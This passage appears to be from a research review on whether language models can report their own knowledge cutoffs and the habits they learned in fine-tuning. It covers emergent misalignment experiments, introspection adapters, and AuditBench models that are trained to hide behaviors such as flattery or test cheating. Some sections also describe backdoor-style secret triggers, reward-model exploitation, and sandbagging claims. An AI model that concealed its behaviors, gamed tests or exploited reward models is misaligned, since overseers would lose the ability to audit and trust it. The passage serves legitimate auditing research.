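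The filter works better for some models. GPT-4o disclaimed 60% of the facts from before its measured cutoff and got 37% of those right, not much more than its 32% on facts from after the cutoff. Two small Qwen models had the opposite fault to GPT-5, claiming to know roughly 70% of the facts but answering only about 37% correctly.

GPT-5's statement "I do not know this value" could be accurate in one sense. A model may be able to recognize the right share price among four options without being able to produce it, as in the experiments where recognition was much easier than recall. The backtest would still be invalid, because a forecast that draws on recognition uses the outcome.

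GPT-5 may also judge whether it knows a fact by the kind of fact it is, much as students judge word pairs by how easy they look. It chose the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. Its claims about interest-rate decisions matched its accuracy far more closely. Few people know what Intel's shares cost at the end of January 2021, and a model could infer from this that it doesn't know either. GPT-5 denied knowing that price but picked the correct one, $55.51.

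This would also weaken the evidence that the claims contain information about individual facts. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 was 18 percentage points more accurate on facts it claimed to know than on facts from the same period that it claimed not to know, but they did not match the facts by kind. A model that claimed to know interest-rate decisions and claimed not to know share prices could produce such a gap without assessing any particular fact.

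### When claims outlast knowledge

The same answers give two dates for each model. Knowledge ends in the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above a threshold:

threshold = chance + ½ × (accuracy on 2015–2020 facts − chance)

If chance accuracy is 27% and a model gets 67% of the 2015–2020 facts right, its threshold is 47%, halfway between the two. The model's claimed knowledge ends in the last quarter in which it claims to know facts at least half as often as it did for 2015–2020.

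| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Knowledge ends | Claims end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | Oct 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | Jul 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

GPT-5 did well on this measure. It claimed to know about events up to the quarter in which its knowledge ended, and the cutoff date it gave was within a month of the developer's. It could have done this by comparing the date in the question with a cutoff it had learned. That simple rule would give the right date but would not show which earlier facts the model knows.

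Llama-3.3-70B gave exactly the cutoff date its developer had published, but its accuracy on the financial facts had fallen to about chance after the second quarter of 2021. Its stated knowledge of such facts extended seven quarters further. Lowering the threshold from halfway between chance and earlier accuracy to a third of the way left this gap at six to seven quarters. The same change widened GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six.

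Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge extended past mid-2021. On questions about news events, its knowledge showed breaks in February and September 2023, so it knew a good deal about 2022 but apparently not the monthly economic figures. Its claims about those figures stopped in early 2023, close to the first of these breaks. The claims may have depended on how well it knew the period in general or on the cutoff date it had learned, and the results can't separate these explanations.

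### Telling a model that it is an earlier date

The last safeguard is an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023. Answer as you would on that date." Qian and colleagues added it to a prompt asking the model to predict the figure for the following month. Each option again paired a value with a claim either to know the outcome already or to be predicting it.

| Model | Claims to know the outcome, without and with the date | Correct answers, without and with the date |
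|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

The declared date nearly eliminated claims of knowledge in three models and increased them in DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy hardly changed in any model. For facts from before its measured cutoff, GPT-5 labeled 99% of its answers as predictions and got 82% of those right. Its accuracy was 39% on facts from after the cutoff, which it had to predict.

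The models' denials under this instruction are not clearly false self-reports. Someone answering as of 31 May 2023 should say that the June figure is unknown, so GPT-5 did part of what the prompt asked. It should also have answered about as badly as a person would have on that date, but it did not. The instruction changed how the model described its answers, but the knowledge stayed in the weights and still affected which option it picked.

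## Reporting behaviors learned in fine-tuning

Text can tell a model its cutoff date, but researchers can teach a model a habit without ever describing it.

Jan Betley and colleagues did this in *Tell me about yourself*, from January 2025. Later papers describe three of its settings. In one, models learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to smaller certain rewards. In another, they learned to write code with security flaws. In the third, they played a game called Make Me Say, in which a model tries to get a person to say a chosen word, such as "ring", without using the word or revealing its aim.

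Fine-tuned models could sometimes name what they had learned when asked about their tendencies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on gambles described its approach to lotteries as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example "The code I write is insecure", from a model trained on flawed code. Betley and colleagues called this ability behavioral self-awareness. It is a case of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from training that is not in its context window.

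### Into misalignment and back

If a self-description depends on a trained behavior, it should change when the behavior changes. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this by changing models' behavior twice. They used emergent misalignment, an effect in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful on unrelated topics too. For example, a model fine-tuned only on wrong trivia answers may start to insult women or recommend threats.

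They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano). They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with incorrect answers, and another copy on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Then they fine-tuned each misaligned model again, on the same trivia questions with correct answers or on programming tasks with secure code. With the three originals, this made 15 models.

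To measure behavior, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts meant to provoke stereotypes, insults or dangerous advice. The model answered each prompt ten times, and a GPT-4.1 judge scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). The researchers averaged the highest score for each prompt and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

They then asked the models about themselves, with no examples of the models' earlier answers in the context window. The questions covered six pairs of traits: good or evil, aligned or misaligned, harmless or harmful, helpful or unhelpful, honest or dishonest, and trusted or feared. Each pair came in four formats:

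- The model chose one of the two words.
- It placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10.
- It rated from 1 to 5 how well a statement such as "I am honest rather than dishonest" described it.
- It received a rule, for example that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German, and the researchers recorded which language it used.

The researchers collected 500 answers for each format and pair and averaged them into a self-rating between 0 (aligned) and 1 (misaligned). In a separate test, the models chose between two courses of action in hypothetical situations, such as whether to tell the truth when doing so conflicted with their objectives. The table gives averages over the three model sizes.

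| Stage | Harmfulness of answers | Harmful choices in hypothetical situations | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

All three measures rose with the bad examples and fell with the good ones. Across the 15 models, the ranking by self-rating agreed fairly well with the ranking by harmfulness (rank correlation 0.79).

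The researchers paraphrased the questions, reversed the order of the options, swapped which language stood for which trait, and reversed the direction of the statements. A model that always picked the first word or always answered in French would therefore score about 0.5 in those formats, whatever its behavior.

With the same controls, random answers also average about 0.5, which makes middling scores harder to interpret. Vaugrante and colleagues note that the models trained on insecure code often produced random or irrelevant output, such as pieces of code. In two of the formats, the researchers scored ambiguous answers as 0.5. Part of the rise in these models' scores, from 0.04 to 0.38, could therefore be noise.

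In the smallest models, self-ratings improved more than behavior did. After retraining on correct trivia, the nano model's harmfulness fell only from 0.73 to 0.60, while its self-rating fell from 0.65 to 0.14. After retraining on secure code, its harmfulness did not fall (0.21 before, 0.23 after), but its self-rating fell from 0.35 to 0.23. One possible reason is that the harmfulness score reflects the worst of ten answers, while a self-rating may reflect how the model usually answers. Anyone relying on the self-ratings would have thought the retraining more successful than it was.

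The trivia models might also have called themselves evil for a simpler reason. After training on 800 wrong answers, a model could give the wrong answer to "Do you view yourself as good or evil?" and say "evil" because it would otherwise have said "good". Retraining on correct answers would reverse this too. The self-rating would rise and fall as it did in the experiment, even if it contained no information about how harmful the model was.

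Some details fit this explanation. The trivia models rated themselves most harshly when they had to choose between two words, the format closest to a quiz, and least harshly on the numerical scale. But it doesn't explain the self-ratings of the models trained on insecure code, which weren't trained on wrong trivia answers. Asking the models about something else, such as whether Paris is in France or whether a rival company's chatbot is good or evil, would help test the explanation.

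Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge a broader version of the problem, that models trained on bad examples may learn to describe themselves as bad without examining themselves. The models' self-descriptions closely match their behavior and reverse after retraining, and the researchers think this suggests that the models hold a consistent internal representation of how they behave. But a learned tendency to describe themselves as bad would probably also fade when the training that caused it is undone.

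### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

A follow-up study, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), found that models' self-descriptions do not always change with their behavior. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion weights, each on a different set of bad examples. They then showed each copy two descriptions of AI systems, one cautious and fair and the other harmful, and asked which it resembled more.

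| Fine-tuning examples | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in ten | Trials in which the model chose the harmful description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports advice, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models trained on security and legal advice were among the most harmful, and they always chose the description of the safe system. But on the rating questions from the GPT-4.1 study, the models in the last three rows scored somewhat closer to "misaligned", between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. So the same model could seem partly aware of its behavior in one format and unaware in another. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, showed a similar but less complete split between the two groups.

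The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The alternative was harmless if the real answer was harmful, and harmful if the real answer was mostly harmless. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was very harmful. A model could produce these results by always choosing the more harmful text, or always the less harmful one, without recognizing its own writing.

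Weckauff and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the idea that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. Examples of dangerous advice imply that the assistant is a malicious character, and such a character would describe itself as malicious, so the model can do the same without any access to its internal states. The explanation accounts for the models that called themselves harmful, but not for the ones that gave harmful answers and still called themselves safe.

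To look for a cause, the researchers compared the models' activations. They computed one direction separating harmful answers from harmless ones, and another separating self-ratings as misaligned from self-ratings as aligned. The two directions were nearly at right angles in every model, which suggests that fine-tuning can change how a model behaves without changing how it describes itself. But the first direction came from full answers to provocative questions and the second from replies to rating questions, so the directions may differ partly because the tasks did. The researchers call this analysis preliminary.

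### How small a change is enough

The self-reports that Betley and colleagues found may need only a very small change to a model. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three settings with Gemma and Qwen models, using LoRA adapters. A layer in a model multiplies its input x by a large table of weights, W. An adapter leaves W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller tables, A and B:

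output = (W + (α/r) × BA) x

Here r is the adapter's rank and α is a constant that sets its strength. If W has 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 64 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 1 adjusts 20,000. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. Multiplying A by x gives one number, and the adapter adds that number times B to the output, scaled by α. The adapter can therefore change the output only along the direction of B, by an amount that depends on the text.

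The researchers put one rank-1 adapter in a single layer of each model and compared it with a much larger adapter covering every layer. They then tried adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that doesn't depend on the text, to the original model's activations. They made one vector from the main direction in which the rank-1 adapter had changed the activations, and trained another directly on the examples. The table shows how often the models described the trained behavior when asked, for instance, "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

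| Trained behavior | Large adapter | Rank-1 adapter | Vector taken from the rank-1 adapter | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Steering the user to "ring" | 72% | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Steering the user to "spring" | 68% | 56% | 53% | 61% |

The rank-1 figures come from whichever layer worked best, so they are somewhat inflated. Even so, a single fixed vector recovered most of the effect in each case, including the game in which the model had to report a word it was trying to make someone else say.

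The vectors did not transfer between behaviors. When the researchers added the vector for risky choices and asked about code, the model described its code as insecure only about 20% of the time. When they added the vector for insecure code and asked about risk, the model described its choices as risky about 10% of the time. The two vectors were also nearly at right angles. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to switch on a general ability to describe oneself. If the model has such an ability, it had it before fine-tuning, and the vector supplies a particular behavior for the model to report.

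Bozoukov and colleagues and Weckauff and colleagues both trained Qwen models on insecure code. The first group's model usually reported that its code was insecure, but the second group's never chose the description of a harmful system. These results would be compatible even if the models and questions had been the same, because a model might be able to report the habit shown in its training examples without reporting the wider harmfulness that came with it.

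### From a risky choice to the word "risk"

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's activations, was enough to teach a model to favor risky or safe choices. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model using rank-64 adapters, which can learn much more than a single direction. They then measured what an adapter in one layer added to the activations at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions pointed along almost the same line at nearly every position, so fine-tuning had mostly taught the model to add the same vector whatever the text.

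To see what that direction meant, they checked which tokens it would make more likely if it acted directly on the model's output. For a model trained to make safe choices, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese and Russian, along with the unrelated word "clarinet". The training examples never labeled an option as safe or risky.

Wang and colleagues propose a hypothesis, which they describe as fuzzy, that fine-tuning on risky choices pushes the model's activations toward a concept of risk it already has. The original model represents such concepts because understanding text requires them, and it uses the same representation in many tasks. Pushing activations toward the concept is a much smaller change than learning a new rule for every kind of gamble, and it lowers the loss just as well. The push would then affect every other task that uses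 the concept, including questions the model never trained on.

One such question is whether it prefers risk or safety. Suppose the model gives each possible answer a score, and the difference between two scores sets their probabilities. Suppose also that the push adds 2 to the score of whichever answer the model associates with risk and takes 2 from the safe one:

| Question | Score of risky answer | Score of safe answer | Probability of risky answer |
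|---|---|---|---|
| A gamble or a sure reward, before fine-tuning | 1.0 | 2.5 | 18% |
| A gamble or a sure reward, after fine-tuning | 3.0 | 0.5 | 92% |
| "Do you prefer risk or safety?", before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5% |
| "Do you prefer risk or safety?", after fine-tuning | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |

When the model is offered a gamble, its possible answers are letters such as A and B, so it has to work out which letter stands for the gamble before the push toward risk can favor it. When the model is asked about its preferences, the word "risk" is itself a possible answer, and the push favors it directly. The model now chooses gambles and also correctly calls itself risk-seeking, and it can give that description without observing or remembering any of its choices.

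A small experiment from March 2026 shows that training on answers can carry over to questions about those answers. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary questions to use one of 50 randomly chosen labels as the first or second word of its reply. Then they asked it questions it had never trained on, such as "What will my first word likely be?", and allowed it to answer only with one of the 50 labels. The fine-tuned model was better at predicting its own words than the original model.

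Naphade and colleagues explain that the model learns to treat the answer to a prompt as the answer to a question about that prompt too. Suppose it has learned to begin its reply to a question about volcanoes with "maple". That question also makes "maple" more probable when it appears inside a request to predict the first word of the reply, and there "maple" is the correct prediction. The model can therefore answer correctly without imagining its reply and inspecting it. The restriction to 50 labels made this even easier, because it ruled out any other reply, such as a refusal or a more usual first word.

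### Self-knowledge or a general shift

*Emergent Introspective Awareness* argues that the results of Betley and colleagues do show a form of self-knowledge, because models could report their tendencies only by using privileged access to their own internals. It also treats the steering-vector result as support. In the paper's own experiments, researchers insert a vector for a concept into a model's activations and test whether the model can report it. A model that can report a push toward risk from a steering vector may be using a similar mechanism.

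The argument has some force because the model's answer depends on the same internal change that produces its risky choices, and the model did not get the answer from any text. If the researchers had trained it to be cautious, it would have answered differently. People may also judge their own appetite for risk by imagining a bet and noticing whether it attracts them, which uses the same preference that would make them place it.

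But Wang and colleagues don't mention a self in their account. A push toward the concept of risk could also make the model more likely to call a stranger, a bank or another chatbot risk-seeking. Its description of itself would then be correct only because the researchers happened to ask about the model, the one thing that had become risk-seeking. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) raise a milder form of this doubt when they note that the training that made models risk-seeking may also have taught them to describe themselves that way.

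The reports in their own experiment were too detailed to come from a single push of this kind. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 imaginary decision-makers, each of whom weighed five features of the options. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between condos that differed in features such as size and ceiling height. The researchers set the weight of each feature at random, between −100 and 100, so general knowledge about what people want was no help. They never showed these weights to the models. When they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature, the answers correlated with the weights the models used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

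A single push toward risk or ceiling height could not produce 500 separate numbers. But each question asked the model to imagine being a named character, so the model may have learned what Macbeth likes and then stated it as a fact about Macbeth. Language models can learn and describe things that have nothing to do with themselves. In another task Wang and colleagues studied, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed mathematical function could later describe it in words. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect. They found that models reported their weights more accurately after training on correct reports, a method other researchers have since developed further.

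The simplest way to tell a general shift from self-knowledge is to ask about someone else. A model trained to gamble could be asked whether its user, its developer or a rival chatbot prefers risk. If it calls all of them risk-seeking, its answer about itself is not specific to itself. K.C.'s descriptions of his own personality lacked such a comparison. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) made a similar comparison for a range of behaviors and found that a model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its behavior about as well as its answers about itself.

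Researchers could also train a model to take risks in its own choices but recommend caution to users, then ask it to describe both behaviors. A model that had only learned a general tendency toward risk or caution would get one of them wrong, so describing both correctly would require the model to have learned whose choices were risky.

A general shift also makes it hard to explain how a model could report a habit that appears only under certain conditions, because the model must describe the condition as well as the habit. Betley and colleagues tested models that took risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and played safe otherwise. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3, the model learned the behavior almost perfectly and applied it to new prompts. But its answers about whether it had such a trigger were much worse than those Betley and colleagues had reported,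 and even worse than the original model's.

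## Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

Models can sometimes describe a habit they learned in fine-tuning without being trained to describe it, but not reliably. Researchers have therefore tried training them to give better descriptions. This requires correct answers to train on, and nobody has a full list of the habits an ordinary model has learned. So the researchers make many copies of one model, fine-tune each copy to have a habit they have chosen, and then train the copies to report their own habits.

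### Hidden topics and secret codes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, named this approach diff interpretation tuning, after the "diff", or difference, between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They made 4,760 copies of a small model, each with its own hidden topic. A copy brought up its topic only when the user's message began with a secret code. Given the right code and asked whether language models are smart, one copy compared them to star players on a basketball team. With a wrong code or none, it answered normally.

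The researchers then trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of the copies, so that each copy with the adapter attached would answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" with its own topic. They tested the adapter on the other 100 copies, whose topics it had not trained on, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For copies of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The copies could name their topics even though the question did not include the code, without which they would not normally bring those topics up.

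A second adapter learned to recover news headlines from copies that had each trained on 100 stories about a single event. It averaged 4.22 on new copies of this kind. Neither adapter could describe the kind of change the other had trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the headline copies, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on the topic copies, about as low as with no adapter.

Diff interpretation tuning also failed to recover the codes. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters to report the three digits that set off each copy's habit. They tried this with five models, and for each one the adapters got all 100 test copies wrong. The copies reacted to their codes, so their weights must have held some information about the codes. The researchers offer an explanation they call partly speculative, comparing the problem to a program that prints "yes" when it receives one particular password.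 Reading the program shows that it can print "yes", but finding the password may be very hard. The Gemma 3 model that took risks only when a trigger appeared had similar trouble reporting that it had a trigger.

### One adapter for hundreds of copies

In April 2026, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, working in a research program at Anthropic, extended the method to larger models and more varied habits in *Introspection Adapters*. They mostly used the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 and made 682 copies with habits from eight categories. One copy mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject, another introduced errors only when a user asked it to fix spelling, and others always recommended the cheapest home or downplayed fire risks.

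The researchers usually produced the fine-tuning examples by instructing the original model to behave in the chosen way and keeping the answers in which it did. For some habits, they also removed answers or rewrote passages that stated the habit outright. The copy that always chose the cheapest home, for example, had to learn this habit from the choices in its examples and the reasoning that accompanied them.

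They then trained the introspection adapter, a single LoRA adapter shared by all the copies. For the copy that misspelled words, the correct report was "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead." Training minimized this loss:

loss(A) = − average of log p(y | x, with weights M + Δᵢ + A)

Here M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that gave copy i its habit, A is the introspection adapter, x is the question, and y is the correct description. The average runs over all copies and questions. The researchers adjusted only A, so that each copy gave a higher probability to the correct description of its own habit.

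A can't reduce this loss very far by making every copy give the same answer. Suppose 100 copies have 100 different habits, and the researchers ask them all the same question. If every copy answers alike, the best A can do is give each description a probability of 1/100, for a loss of ln(100), or about 4.6. The loss can go lower only if the answer depends on Δᵢ, because nothing else differs between the copies. The adapter could still memorize which description belongs to which copy, so the researchers have to test it on copies it was not trained on.

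The first stage rewards correct reports but doesn't train against any particular invented one, so Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage that used direct preference optimization. For this stage, they used the 10% of habits they had kept out of the first. They asked the copies with these habits about themselves, and a language model graded each report from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the copy's actual habit. If a copy withholds information from users who might harm animals, the report "I try to be helpful and accurate in my responses" would score 3, because it is true of almost any assistant.

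The researchers then paired a good report with a worse one about the same copy. The good report needed a score of at least 7 and a lead of at least 2 points. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated habits. In its standard form, the loss for each pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the better report − gain of the worse report))

A report's gain is the rise in its log probability since the end of the first stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start of the second stage both gains are zero, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the accurate report's gain is 1 and the invented report's is −1, then with β set to 1 the loss falls to 0.13. This stage improved reports on familiar kinds of habit, and the improvement was larger on AuditBench, a set of test models that some of the same researchers had helped build.

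### Named habits and a missing objective

AuditBench contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 worrying behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. In the standard test, another language model investigates one of these models by talking to it and using whatever tool the researchers provide. The investigator then submits ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeds if any of them is right.

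The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The 59% doesn't measure the adapter alone, because the investigator could also learn from ordinary conversation and had ten guesses. When the researchers questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their behavior correctly at least once. Shenoy and colleagues note that this measure ignores false descriptions.

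The researchers also tested a model that its makers had trained to exploit a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The model had 52 habits, all aimed at getting high scores. Over 100 questions, it named 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a habit it had developed without direct training. But it never stated that it was trying to get high scores. The adapter had learned to name one habit per copy, so it had no practice in naming an objective behind several habits. Shenoy and colleagues also tested models whose makers had deliberately hidden harmful behavior or abilities, with partial success.

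The adapters worked better with larger models. The researchers trained adapters on three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on new habits from the same categories. The share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for the model with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, so model size alone does not explain the improvement.

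The 77.3% applies only to familiar kinds of habit. In another experiment with the 14-billion-weight model, training on more categories raised the share of correct descriptions of familiar kinds from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. For the unfamiliar behaviors in AuditBench, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, with no further improvement after that. Shenoy and colleagues had gone well beyond diff interpretation tuning, but unfamiliar behaviors were still described much less accurately.

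Part of the problem is that an adapter can memorize the copies it is trained on. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained introspection adapters on 520 of the Qwen3 copies that Shenoy and colleagues had released. After 300 updates, the standard adapter's loss on these copies was close to zero, and its AuditBench results had already peaked. The researchers then made extra training models by averaging the weights of two copies. A mixture of the tidal-pool copy and a copy that adds made-up times to its answers should show some of both habits, so the adapter was trained on a description that combined them. Adding these mixtures raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to 20%.

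The adapter doesn't seem to need a written description of the behavior in the training text. Half of the AuditBench models learned their behavior from synthetic documents, which could have given them a description to repeat, and the other half learned it from example conversations. The gains that Boëlle and colleagues report imply that the standard adapter was right about 17% to 18% of the time on the conversation models and 8% to 20% of the time on the document models.

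### Drawing out knowledge or inventing it

Shenoy and colleagues argue that their adapter draws out knowledge the model already has, rather than teaching it a new ability. Their main evidence is that very small adapters work. On the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer did 68.9% as well as a rank-16 adapter in every layer. A fixed vector added at one layer made correct reports 2.38 times as common as without an adapter.

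The fixed vector is strong evidence for part of their claim. It is the same for every copy, so it can't contain any one copy's particular habit. When a copy correctly reports that it mentions tidal pools, that detail has to come from its own weights. The vector can only make the copy more likely to report whatever is unusual about it.

The researchers also examined a copy that added a warning about hazards and protective gear to every sentence, using the same kind of check as Wang and colleagues to see which words the activations at each layer favored. Without an adapter, words related to the habit appeared in the middle layers but faded before the last ones. With the adapter, they lasted to the final layer and the copy named its habit. This is a single example, and it may not show knowledge about the habit, since a model inclined to write safety warnings would have words about safety in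 its activations anyway. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapter produces introspection in the strict sense of privileged access to facts about oneself.

In another test, they began with two models that already had an AuditBench behavior. One gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the other cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. They made copies of each model with additional habits and trained an adapter to report only those habits. When they attached the adapter to the starting model, 8% to 10% of its answers described the original behavior, compared with none without the adapter. The share was 22% to 26% when they added the behavior after training the adapter. So the adapter can report some habits that were present throughout its training, though less often than habits added afterward.

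The main evidence against relying on these reports is that models with the adapter often report habits they don't have. A model with none of the habits in the adapter's training set tends to claim some of them anyway. Shenoy and colleagues found this especially pronounced in the original model, before any of their fine-tuning, where many of the reported habits came from the training copies. In one test, 15.8% of the answers from AuditBench models claimed that the model deliberately did badly at some tasks, although none of them did.

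The training set may explain much of this. Every copy in it had a habit to report, so "nothing unusual" was never the right answer. An adapter trained this way learns to make a model report a habit, and learns which habits are likely. When Shenoy and colleagues included copies that played harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert, in the training set, the share of correct answers on the same AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the harmless copies made the adapter less likely to produce reports of harmful behavior, although results also varied between training runs.

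These findings are compatible with the claim that small adapters draw out habits that models really have. An adapter may push every model to report a habit. If the model has a strong one, the report comes from its weights, and if it doesn't, the adapter's training supplies a plausible substitute. A reader can't easily tell the two cases apart. Training on yes-or-no questions may help, since an adapter trained this way was more than 90% accurate at judging whether a copy had a proposed habit. But every copy had some habit, so this doesn't show that an ordinary model with the adapter could say that it has none.

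### Side effects of fine-tuning

In these experiments, the researchers asked about a habit they had deliberately trained into the model. Developers often need to know about changes they did not intend, such as whether fine-tuning a customer-service model has made it more willing to help with fraud. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (August 2026) studied such changes in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of a Qwen3 and a Gemma 3 model from Hugging Face, a website where people publish models. Many of these versions had nothing to do with safety.

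To find out what had changed, the researchers gave each version and its original 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful help:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

If the average for fraud rose from 1.4 to 1.7, the shift would be +0.3, and the correct report would be "slightly riskier". Shifts smaller than 0.08 in either direction counted as "largely unchanged", and shifts of 0.60 or more as "substantially" safer or riskier. The researchers trained adapters to report these measured shifts instead of the chosen habits. They used nine categories for training and kept the other four for testing, along with versions from publishers who were not in the training set.

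They compared the standard adapter with a new design. In a standard adapter, each layer computes:

output = Wx + Δᵢx + BAx

Here x is the layer's input, W holds the original weights, and B and A are the adapter's two tables. The adapter processes x but can't separately process Δᵢx, fine-tuning's contribution at that layer. The new design gives the adapter Wx and Δᵢx as separate inputs, so it can distinguish the original computation from the change. Goel and colleagues had listed the lack of access to the original model as a weakness of their method.

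The table shows how often each method correctly reported whether a version had become safer, riskier or neither. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Method | Qwen3: new versions, familiar categories | Qwen3: new versions, new categories | Gemma 3: new versions, familiar categories | Gemma 3: new versions, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 65% | 48% | 54% | 51% |
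| Asking the model without an adapter | 13% | 22% | 29% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 66% | 45% | 51% | 47% |
| Standard adapter | 72% | 47% | 53% | 44% |
| New design | 73% | 56% | 61% | 52% |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing. The standard adapter clearly beat a baseline that always gives the same answer only for Qwen3 on familiar categories. When both the version and the category were new, it was less accurate than the baseline. It still captured some information, because it scored higher than the baseline on a measure that weights rare and common answers equally (34 against 22 for Qwen3, and 37 against 23 for Gemma 3). The new design improved Qwen3's results on both measures. For Gemma 3, it was about as accurate as the baseline and scored only 26 on the balanced measure, so it probably favored the common answers.

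Yoshida and colleagues conclude that accuracy at choosing a label doesn't establish a clear advantage over the classifier. Unlike a classifier, an adapter can also write an account of what changed. In all six comparisons, the models wrote better accounts with either adapter than without one. But an adapter can improve the accounts by learning what they usually contain, for example that a model still refuses most requests but adds longer explanations. The comparison with an untrained model doesn't show whether the improvement comes from this or from knowledge of a particular version.

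### A change in behavior without its history

The adapters report what fine-tuning changed because the correct answers they were trained on described those changes. In the experiments by Shenoy and colleagues, a correct report named a habit, such as introducing spelling errors. Yoshida and colleagues had a language model write the example accounts and instructed it not to speculate about training data, objectives or causes. Goel and colleagues asked their copies what topic they had been "trained on", but a copy could answer from its inclination to talk about basketball, without any information about its training examples.

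Some reports describe the fine-tuning examples more closely than the model's behavior. Shenoy and colleagues made copies with rare habits by including the habit in only 6% to 15% of the examples, and some of these copies never showed it in tests. The adapter still trained on the intended habit as the correct answer, so the "correct" report for those copies described what the researchers had tried to teach, whether or not the copy had learned it. Leaving these copies out made little difference to the results.

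Even then, the reports contained nothing about the fine-tuning process, such as how many examples there were, which came first or who wrote them. Researchers could try to train an adapter to answer some of these questions, since a model in an earlier experiment practiced on thousands of correct answers and learned to name the stage in which it had trained on an alias. The adapters in these studies had no such practice. If one of them makes a model report that it downplays fire risks, a developer can test for that behavior but would have to search the training data to find its source.

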